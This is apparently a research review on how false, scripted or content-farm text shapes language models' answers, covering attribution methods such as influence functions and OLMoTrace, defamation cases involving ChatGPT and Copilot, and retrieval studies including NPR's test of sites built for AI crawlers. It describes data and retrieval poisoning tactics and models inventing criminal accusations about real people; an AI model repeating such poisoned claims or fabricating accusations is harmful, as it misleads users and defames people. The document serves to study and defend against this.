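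After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The unscripted articles covered the same topics in the same period, so the choice of events alone cannot explain the difference. The scripted articles may have differed in tone, the facts they included or how often they repeated certain phrases, and the experiment does not separate these.

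Waight and colleagues also found that 3.1 million documents in an open collection of Chinese web text shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. They made up 1.64% of all documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus. Similarly, blocking one content farm would leave copies of its articles on other sites.

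Commercial models show a related pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answers more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%. Messing, one of the researchers, dates the original tests to 2023 and 2024 and reports that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media substantially more often. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a later audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Answers in a country's own language favoured the people in power more when its media were less free. These comparisons between languages are correlations, and other writing in each language could contribute to the differences.

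Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution has most influence when it publishes a lot of consistently phrased text in a language that is rare in the training data. Content farms that repeat one headline about a minor official could meet the conditions of volume and consistency on a small scale, because so little else has been written about that person. But *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that further training on partisan news and social media shifted the political leanings of two older models mostly by small amounts.

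Negative coverage of one person may affect how a model writes about others with the same first name. In *You are grounded!* (2020), several versions of GPT-2 completed sentences about people identified only by a first name. Donald, Bernie and Hillary were among the names with the most negative completions, probably because the models associated them with famous politicians. Current models use context much better, so this effect may now be weaker.

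None of these studies varied how sensational the coverage of a person was while keeping the facts the same. The bushfire results suggest that such an experiment should check whether a model gets every date and sum in Holt's biography right but still describes Holt as a "disgraced" mayor who fled a scandal.

### Training on text marked as false

A fact-check usually has to repeat a claim in order to deny it, so it could teach a model the claim. Slocum and colleagues placed warning notices on their documents, but the notices had little or no effect on models' belief in plausible falsehoods. However, the text under those notices still presented the claims as true, whereas a good fact-check argues against the claim throughout.

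The sentence "Holt did not take a bribe" trains a model to predict "bribe" after "did not take a". This may strengthen the connection between Holt's name and bribery, though it does not directly make the accusation more probable. If the article also quotes the false headline, the model also trains on the accusation itself, in a context that identifies it as false. The model could then retain the accusation without the context. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) describes earlier studies in which models were insensitive to words such as "not" when they filled in missing words. Those studies used older models and tested how they processed a sentence, not what they learned from training on a denial.

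A correction can leave out the false claim. In the bushfire experiment, the corrected posts described charges instead of arrests, and the models trained on them rarely repeated the arrest story. Tian and Rizoiu had left out the one Facebook post that rebutted the claim, so they did not compare the two kinds of correction. An article that explains the budget dispute may be safer for Holt than one that denies the bribe, because it gives the model the true account without the accusation.

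The framing of a false claim can also affect a model's wider behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used 12 events whose real outcomes a model already knew. One set of training texts told the model to answer with a false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another described a coherent world in which that outcome and its consequences had happened, and presented the outcome as something the model knew to be true. The two sets caused different degrees of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. The experiment does not show how models respond to fact-checks, because the first set told the model to hide the falsehood, which is the opposite of fact-checking. The coherent false world is closer to a content farm's work, because a fabricated story about Holt would also describe the investigation and public outrage that supposedly followed.

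## Tracing a false answer back to its source

A probe can show that a model believes Mayor Holt took a bribe, but not where the belief came from. The model may have learned the claim from a document that states it, such as a content farm's rewrite. It may have pieced the claim together from true documents, for instance by linking Holt to bribery after training on reports that Holt had opened an inquiry into bribes at the town hall. Or it may have invented the claim as a plausible guess, because officials who resign suddenly often do so over a scandal.

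A developer's options depend on where the false claim came from. If it came from a false rewrite, removing that rewrite from the next training corpus could help. If it came from accurate reports about the inquiry, removing them would also remove true information. If the model invented the claim, there is no document to remove. The boundaries between these origins are not sharp, because even an invented claim draws on patterns in the training text, though the articles behind those patterns are about other people.

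### Three false accusations

*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. A gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had sued the attorney general of Washington State. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link instead, and ChatGPT said it could not open the link. After several more attempts, it wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation as its treasurer.

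The model cannot have learned this from coverage of the lawsuit, because its training data ended before the foundation sued, as Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters was a media spokesperson for the foundation, so the model may have combined this real connection with an invented accusation of the kind that often appears in lawsuits. It could conceivably have drawn on an older false article about Walters, but neither account mentions one.

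A Georgia court dismissed Walters's defamation suit in May 2025. It held that Riehl had not believed the output, that Walters had shown no negligence by OpenAI, and that he had suffered no damage. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false, and he could not. The court did not decide where the accusation came from, because none of these grounds depended on it.

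Less is known about the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. A complaint that the privacy group noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority states that this story was false, but that the answer correctly gave Holmen's hometown and the number and sex of his children.

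The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between Holmen's name and any murder case. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT learned the falsehood from its training data, though a web corpus contains much that newspaper archives do not. The correct details in the answer are harder to explain, because Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat and may have supplied some of them himself, and noyb has not published the whole conversation. noyb says that other accounts produced the same answer, but it has shared no evidence of this, and The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI said the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT.

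noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" its model to give accurate results about Holmen. Such training might correct the direct answer without repairing everything that depends on it, as happened in the experiments with false capitals. If the model made up the murders, cleaning the training data would not help much either.

The clearest example of an assembled falsehood is the case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot portrayed as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on. The Decoder attributes such errors to misread sources or confusion between people with the same name. A court reporter's name appears at the top of many articles about abuse and fraud, and perhaps in little other text, so a system that links names to nearby crimes could accuse the reporter even if every article were accurate. Copilot can also search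 the web, so it may have made the connection while reading Bernklau's articles rather than during training.

Content farms could cause the same kind of error on a larger scale. BNN Breaking's software put employees' names on articles at random, so an accurate crime story could appear under the name of someone who had nothing to do with it.

People outside OpenAI and Microsoft can't search those companies' training data, so they can only infer where the three accusations came from. Researchers have therefore developed their tracing methods on open models, whose weights and training text they can examine.

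### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to search the training text for the words of the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For the largest of them, with 32 billion parameters, it searches 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. The system finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match cannot run across the end of a sentence.
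2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens, so long phrases with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
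5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

All this takes about 4.5 seconds on average. The system uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the system finds where the phrase would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side.

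This method fails when the source is a rewrite. Suppose a model answers that "Holt stepped down after accepting a bribe from a developer", and it learned this from a rewrite that reads "the mayor quit over payments from a builder". The longest phrase the two sentences share is "from a". Numbers can also change, as they did in the bushfire experiment.

A word-for-word match can also point to the wrong document. The sentence "a rival alleged that Holt took a bribe" contains "Holt took a bribe", so an accurate article can look like the source of the accusation. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. A human expert rated the documents for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document shown averaged 1.90, and the first five averaged 1.43. The researchers later adjusted the settings, using GPT-4o as the judge,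 but the scores remained in this range.

*NanoKnow* counted the documents that support an answer. This method has a similar limitation, because a document can support an answer even if the model didn't learn the answer from it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if a particular document had carried slightly more or less weight in training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the standard formula for the influence of a document d on an answer q:

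influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(q) is the model's loss on the answer, and L(d) is its loss on the document. ∇ is the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an adjustment that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training corpus curves as the weights change. Its inverse gives less weight to changes that would sharply increase that loss.

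Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the answer "Holt took a bribe" is (2, 1). Article A has the gradient (1, 0) and article B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and B scores 1, so A seems more influential. If the Hessian shows that the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 2/4 = 0.5 and leaves B's at 1, so B becomes more influential.

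For a model with eight billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to calculate or store. Methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC approximate it in different ways. Researchers also need a gradient for every training document they want to compare.

A score for one document does not measure the combined effect of many documents that repeat the same claim. Suppose again that seven articles give the true reason for Holt's resignation, three give a bribe as the reason, and a content farm adds 20 rewrites that repeat the bribe claim. A model that matches frequencies gives the bribe a probability of 23/30, or about 0.77. Removing one rewrite lowers this to 22/29, a change of only 0.008. Removing all 20 lowers it to 0.3, a change of 0.47, which is almost three times the total of 20 separate changes of 0.008. Each rewrite can therefore look harmless even though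 the group has changed the model's answer.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Most early work applied influence functions to small models or to a small part of the training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version called TrackStar to an eight-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4.

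TrackStar calculates the gradient for each passage and divides each number by its typical size, so that a few volatile weights do not dominate. It compresses the result from billions of numbers to 65,536 by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It then applies an approximate Hessian, which also reduces the influence of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their format. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, because long irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest, and scores each passage by the dot product of its gradient and the answer's. The score is highest when the two gradients point in the same direction. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

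The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a program that searches by meaning, on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they took the ten passages that each method ranked highest. Another language model judged whether any of these passages stated the fact. To test whether the passages influenced the answer, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

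| Method | Facts for which one of the top ten passages stated the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more than twice as much. Search mistakes don't fully explain the difference. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

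Many of the influential passages supplied only part of an answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the highest-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. In another case, the highest-ranked passage for a question about a writer's native language gave only the writer's birthplace, Amsterdam. The model seems to have assembled these true answers, and it could assemble false ones in the same way.

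Influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer, so the two measures may agree more closely in today's models. The test of influence is also limited because it measures what one more exposure does to a finished model, while an investigator wants to know what the original exposures did. If a model has already learned a claim thoroughly, another copy of the article it came from may change very little.

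### Tracing wrong answers

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were in fact correct. For example, Ricky Gervais is both an actor and a comedian, but the model's answer of "actor" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "comedian". The top passage called him a "brilliant British actor, director and writer".

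Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as one of the names. The researchers infer that the model's wrong answers are often guesses from partial information. This evidence suggests that false documents explain relatively few errors about basic facts, and that the model pieces together or invents most of them.

That conclusion may not hold for false news about politicians. TrackStar often misses passages that state a claim, so such passages probably exist for more than 28.5% of the wrong answers. The questions also covered facts such as countries and occupations, which few people have a reason to falsify. And C4 dates from 2019, before AI-written content farms existed.

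### Tests with known sources

To test a tracing method, researchers need cases where they already know the source. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier tests were too easy for word search. The documents labelled as sources usually shared names and phrases with the question and answer, so BM25, a word-search method, could find them without any information about the model. Shared words are a confounder in such tests because they make a document look like the source whether or not the model learned from it.

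Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The documents then all gave the same false account, much as rewrites with a shared error do. The table shows the percentage of the supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia (1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
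|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of the model's internal values | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Similarity of gradients, ignoring their size | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Similarity of gradients, including their size | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |

Gradients beat BM25, a word-search method, by a wide margin when the researchers ignored the gradients' size, but did worse than BM25 when they included it. On the largest model, even the version that ignored size did no better than a simple comparison of internal values, which does not estimate cause.

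Style can also mislead these methods. Another task in *DATE-LM* was to find a few dozen unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Gradient methods became much less accurate when the harmless examples included safe replies to unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe material. A fact-check about Holt resembles the story it refutes, so an investigator who relied on these methods might blame the fact-check for the false answer.

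Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test with even closer look-alikes. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist and trained nine open models on the articles and on variants of them, including paraphrases. One kind of variant, the anti-document, kept an article's subject, names and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. Similarly, an accurate article about Holt's resignation shares its subject, names and much of its wording with a rewrite that adds the bribe, but does not contain the false claim.

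The researchers then asked the models about the articles, sometimes disguising the questions, for example by putting them inside a role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text. A method succeeded if it ranked any valid version of the source among its top ten documents. The best of 11 existing search methods did so 37.3% of the time on average. The researchers also trained a ranking program for the task, partly by showing it anti-documents as wrong answers, and it reached 52.2%. A method that combined text search with the model's internal values reached 42.3% without such training.

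Even the best program missed the source almost half the time, in a collection far smaller than a real corpus. It had also trained on thousands of answers with known sources, which an investigator would not have for Holt. Its task was to find documents that support an answer, so a high rank does not show that a document led the model to give that answer.

### Why copies are hard to trace

Gradient methods are less accurate at tracing a false claim when many content farms repeat it, even though the repetition should leave more evidence. Yu and colleagues showed this by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They varied how many documents taught each fact, and worded every document differently. For a fact taught by N documents, a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top N.

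With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC to 0.45. With added documents that looked like the test question but dealt with another function, TRAK scored almost zero however many documents there were. Word search did well throughout because the functions had unique names.

The researchers identified two causes. First, the usual methods average the influence of every token in a document, although only a few tokens state the fact. In a 500-word rewrite about Holt, the word "bribe" might appear twice among hundreds of words about the council. Second, the standard loss gives almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. If p is the probability of a token, its gradient is

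∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

p / (1 − p) is the token's odds, so the right-hand side is the gradient of a loss based on odds, multiplied by 1 − p. When p is 0.5, the standard gradient is half as large as the odds-based one, and when p is 0.99, it is a hundredth as large. A model that has trained on the bribe claim many times predicts it confidently, so the words it learned the claim from contribute almost nothing to the calculation.

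Yu and colleagues therefore used the odds-based loss and averaged only the scores of each document's highest-scoring tokens. Together, the two changes raised the average score by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In one experiment with 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method's score rose from 0.01 to a perfect 1.00.

They then tested the odds-based loss on a different set of facts by removing the documents that each method ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring how much its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found documents the model relied on. At the largest number of removals, the fall increased from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. These results are encouraging, but every answer in the invented tests was a single token. Each model had also just trained on the facts in question, whereas a claim about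 Holt would be in a few articles among billions.

Developers could also build models whose answers are easier to trace. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, a model that makes its predictions partly through internal patterns called prototypes. Researchers can inspect these directly instead of estimating influence afterwards. Linking prototypes to individual documents remains future work.

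### Errors in the data and errors in the answers

A model that repeats a false claim found in its training corpus did not necessarily learn it there. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested for a link between errors in the corpus and models' repetition of them, and did not find one. The study used errors that official publishers had later corrected, so the right version was not in dispute. In one European Union directive, for example, the French text required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two.

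EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law for training legal models, contains the laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrections in it. Of the 2,082 corrections for which a text search could tell the original and corrected versions apart, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing. In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the substance of the law, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the law's scope. Excluding corrections to scope, which are the most debatable, 20 did.

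Gracia searched the French and Italian parts of FineWeb2 for 1,764 errors and found at least 124 uncorrected, 113 of them in copies on sites outside the EU's own. A collection of research called peS2o also held about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted, and for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Gracia then asked five models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, 59 questions whose answers depended on the correction. In 167 of the 295 answers, the models gave neither version. Only one answer said that the model did not know. Of the 127 answers that gave one version or the other, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one, with a wide plausible range of 31% to 60%.

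A rate of 45% is also close to what random guessing between the two versions would produce, and a further test suggests that the models could barely tell which version applied. When they saw both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

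Gracia looked for a link between the dataset and the errors by comparing a legal model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the errors from the dataset, it should have scored them higher more often than the general model did. Gracia had predicted a difference of at least five percentage points. The legal model scored the erroneous version higher in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

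This does not prove that the dataset had no effect. The general model may already have trained on the same laws, and the comparison used an older kind of model that fills in missing words. The study also relied on a single AI model, Claude, for nearly all its judgements. Six of its quality checks failed, and none of its questions covered passages that had never needed correction. Gracia, who co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool used in the study, reports these problems openly.

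### Retraining without the rewrites

None of these studies traces a model's false belief about a real public figure to copies on content farms. The nearest case is Ricky Gervais, whose supposedly wrong occupation was correct. The most convincing way to establish such a link would be to train an open model twice, once on its full corpus and once without the rewrites, and compare the results. The effect of the rewrites on a false claim would be

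effect = P(claim | full corpus) − P(claim | corpus without the rewrites)

Researchers would first choose people and false claims by checking news reports, before looking at any model's answers. Otherwise they might pick only claims that a model repeats. They would then search the corpus for each person's name and sort the articles into accurate reports, false rewrites and corrections. For someone like Holt, a name search followed by careful reading would be more reliable than an influence score, since there are only a few dozen articles. There are too many articles about a president for anyone to read, and a model could still learn the claim from rewrites that the researchers missed, which would make the rewrites' effect look too small.

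Training even a medium-sized model from scratch is expensive, but one pair of models could test many people at once. Suppose researchers choose 200 local officials, then remove the false rewrites about a random half of the officials from the first model's corpus and those about the other half from the second's. Every official then has one model trained with the rewrites and one trained without. The two models should otherwise be nearly alike, because the removed articles would be a tiny part of each corpus. The researchers would still need several training runs, because chance alone can change the results, as it did in the bushfire experiment.

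A further corpus could replace the false rewrites with accurate ones of the same length. Removing the rewrites also removes much of what makes Holt recognisable to the model. With accurate replacements, the model would still learn who Holt is. The three corpora together would help distinguish the possible origins:

| Rewrites removed | Rewrites replaced with accurate ones | Likely origin of the bribe claim |
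|---|---|---|
| Claim disappears | Claim disappears | Learned from the false rewrites |
| Claim disappears | Claim remains | Assembled or invented, once the model has learned enough about Holt to answer |
| Claim remains | Claim remains | Learned from other documents, assembled or invented |

In the last case, the researchers could remove other articles, such as the accurate reports about Holt's bribery inquiry. For a court reporter like Bernklau, they could keep the articles but delete the bylines. If the accusation then disappeared, the model had produced it by linking the reporter's name to the crimes in the stories.

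*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the effect of removing a document does not tell us the effect of giving it more weight or replacing it with other text. The paper also describes an experiment on toxic language in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. A high score is therefore a reason to test a document, but the test is still necessary.

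Unlearning, in which researchers train a finished model to suppress a piece of information, takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Matlin and colleagues consider it an imperfect proxy, because the suppressed information can return after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. A model that stopped mentioning the bribe might also get the dates of Holt's time as mayor wrong. Researchers can also resume training from a copy of the model saved partway through, once with the rewrites and once without. This also takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but it measures only the rewrites' effect on a model that has already learned a great deal, and the effects of any rewrites in the earlier training would remain.

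The model would also have to be large enough to remember minor officials. A comparison using a model as small as the 561-million-parameter nanochat would probably find no effect, regardless of what the content farms had published. The result would apply directly only to the model tested, because commercial developers use different corpora, filters and later training. Only OpenAI could carry out the same comparison for ChatGPT.

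## What happens when a chatbot reads content farms while answering

A false story about Mayor Holt can also reach a chatbot's users through retrieval, without ever entering a training corpus. An answer with search typically takes four steps, and a content farm can affect each of them:

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. If the user asks about "the Holt bribery scandal", the model will probably search for pages about a bribe, even if there was none.
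2. A search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them. A content farm's page can rank highly if it matches the query closely or if few other pages do.
3. The system selects some of the results and places their text in the model's input. Several rewrites of one article can fill most of the available places.
4. The model writes an answer from this text and links to some of the pages. It can repeat a page's error or add its own, for example by dropping the words "a rival alleged".

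Soon after Google added AI summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results, some users got advice from them to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. The advice apparently came from joking Reddit posts and articles in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, according to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025). The search had found pages on the right subject, but the model presented the jokes as real advice.

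### NPR's test of ChatGPT

In October 2026 the US public radio broadcaster NPR tested whether chatbots would cite a network of 37 new websites that mostly promote Democratic candidates. Ten of the sites pose as local news outlets, and each of those backs one candidate in a competitive House race. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes the test. NPR wrote 37 questions and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search each one once. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 responses. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time.

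Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites did not appear on Google's first page of results either. Earlier in the month, at least one had appeared there, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, before Google acted on what it called a policy violation. Gemini's better result may therefore be due more to Google's ranking than to the model's judgement of the pages.

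One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When asked which candidates cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and cited the Beacon. After OpenAI replied to NPR's findings, NPR ran a query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but called McCann's plan the most detailed in only some of the answers, so a single answer is a poor measure of what users will read.

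Most of the sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as voting records. NPR's test did not measure whether ChatGPT's answers were false, but it does show how quickly a new site can become a source for them. All 37 sites were set up on 15 September, about five weeks before the test, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes.

The operator also designed the sites for chatbots. They explicitly allow many AI crawlers, present many articles as questions and answers, and include a file called llms.txt that lists their articles in plain text. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found the same kind of file on the website of the Hanover Institute, an Israeli-funded operation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* reports that the institute's site published more than half a million words in nine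 days.

### Separating the weights from the pages

ChatGPT's answer about McCann reveals almost nothing about its weights. The Beacon did not exist before 15 September, so a model in public use in October can hardly have trained on its articles. Dates are less helpful for a claim that has been online for years, because the model could have learned it in training, read it while answering, or both. A researcher can then ask the same question many times with search switched off and many times with it on. For Holt, the comparison could turn out in several ways:

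| Usual answer without search | Usual answer with search | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Budget dispute | Bribe | The retrieved pages supplied the false claim |
| Bribe | Budget dispute | Accurate pages overrode a false claim in the weights |
| Bribe | Bribe | The weights favour the claim, and the pages may also support it |
| No answer | Bribe | The pages supplied the claim, or made the model willing to state one it had already learned |

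The last two rows need a further test. The researcher could save the retrieved pages, replace Holt's name with an invented one and give them to the model again. If the model still reports a bribe, the pages are enough to produce the answer. The researcher could also supply pages that describe Holt's career but not the resignation. If the model reports a bribe then, the claim must come from the weights or from a guess.

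Researchers can test an open model without a search system. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes such a test on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before it was trained as a chatbot. The researchers gave the model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the article almost word for word. The model had no access to the web, so the text must have come from its weights.

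The same method found no trace of articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Even a positive result shows only that a model has memorised a text, not that it believes the claim.

### When a page contradicts what a model has learned

A model that reads a false page may still give the answer it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured how often this happens in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They repeated this for 218 countries with many false capitals, and for five other kinds of fact.

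On average, the models gave the memorised answer for 58% of questions about official languages, 30% about capitals, 22% about athletes' sports, and 7% about companies' founders. A low figure can mean either that the false statement overrode a memorised answer or that the model had none. When the researchers asked the questions without the false statement, the smaller models did not name any book's author correctly. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters usually answered correctly about capitals and languages, but often gave the false answer when the statement was included.

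Larger models relied more on memory, though model families differed widely. In 17 of the 31 models, memory was clearly stronger for countries that people write about more often. A president would therefore have some protection that Holt lacks against a false page. But this pattern disappeared in two of the larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They may have been trained on so much text that their memory is strong even for rarely mentioned countries. Or the frequency estimates, which came from a general word list, may not match Qwen3's training data.

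The wording of a question could matter more than any of this. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Later training to follow instructions had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory in Qwen3 but increased it in one version of Ministral, another model family.

A content farm's article is also longer than one sentence. When the researchers replaced the false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, every model followed the false text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The experiment may underestimate the danger to Holt, because most models' training data contains strong evidence that London is not the capital of Poland but may contain nothing that contradicts the bribe.

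### A single unreliable page

A careful chatbot would decline to answer if its only source were unreliable. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this by asking models about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the answers could not come from training data. They gave each model 15 irrelevant web pages and one document that contained the answer, written in the style of a source such as a fan-fiction site or an anonymous conspiracy theorist. They instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if it was unsure.

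Every model gave the unreliable document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. Yet the models could correctly rank the sources by trustworthiness when asked. They also did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. They seem to use their knowledge of sources mainly to choose between answers, and much less to reject the only answer available. If a search for Holt returns only a content farm's story, a model like these would probably repeat it.

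Models that reason step by step before answering did better, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current chatbots may perform better.

Content farms are harder to spot than fan fiction. The researchers also paired 413 Reuters articles with articles from unreliable news sites on the same events. They then inserted a harmless invented detail about a person, such as a shirt colour, with a different version in each article. Models made more mistakes on these pairs than on the artificial documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the two articles were harder to tell apart because their styles were similar. A content farm's rewrite would be hard to tell from the original article for the same reason.

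### Two copies against a better source

Search often returns several pages that disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters choose between them. They took 373 invented people, organisations and other subjects, and made 7,440 pairs of fact tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to pick one of the two versions. The researchers first gave it the tables without naming a source, then attributed each table to an invented one. The effect of the sources was

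preference = P(version A | sources named) − P(version A | no sources named)

Suppose a model reads two accounts of why Holt resigned, one citing a budget dispute and the other a bribe. When neither account has a source, the model gives the budget dispute a probability of 0.50. If attributing the dispute to a newspaper and the bribe to a social media user raises this to 0.62, the model's preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to favour one answer for reasons other than its source.

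Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and slightly favoured those from the same place as the subject. These preferences are based on names and labels in the input, unlike the writing-style preferences that models learn in training.

The researchers invented all of the newspapers, using common naming patterns such as a made-up town followed by "Herald", so the models were giving credit to names with no track record. A content farm can get the same credit by adopting a newspaper-style name, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon.

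The preference for better sources was also easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues repeated the social media users' version while the government's version appeared once, and compared three ways of doing so:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
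| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, but it changed the models' preference almost as much as a copy from someone else. Two users who agreed in a single table had little effect. The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported the claim.

Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Further training worked better. The researchers trained the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. Together, these changes reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between government and social media.

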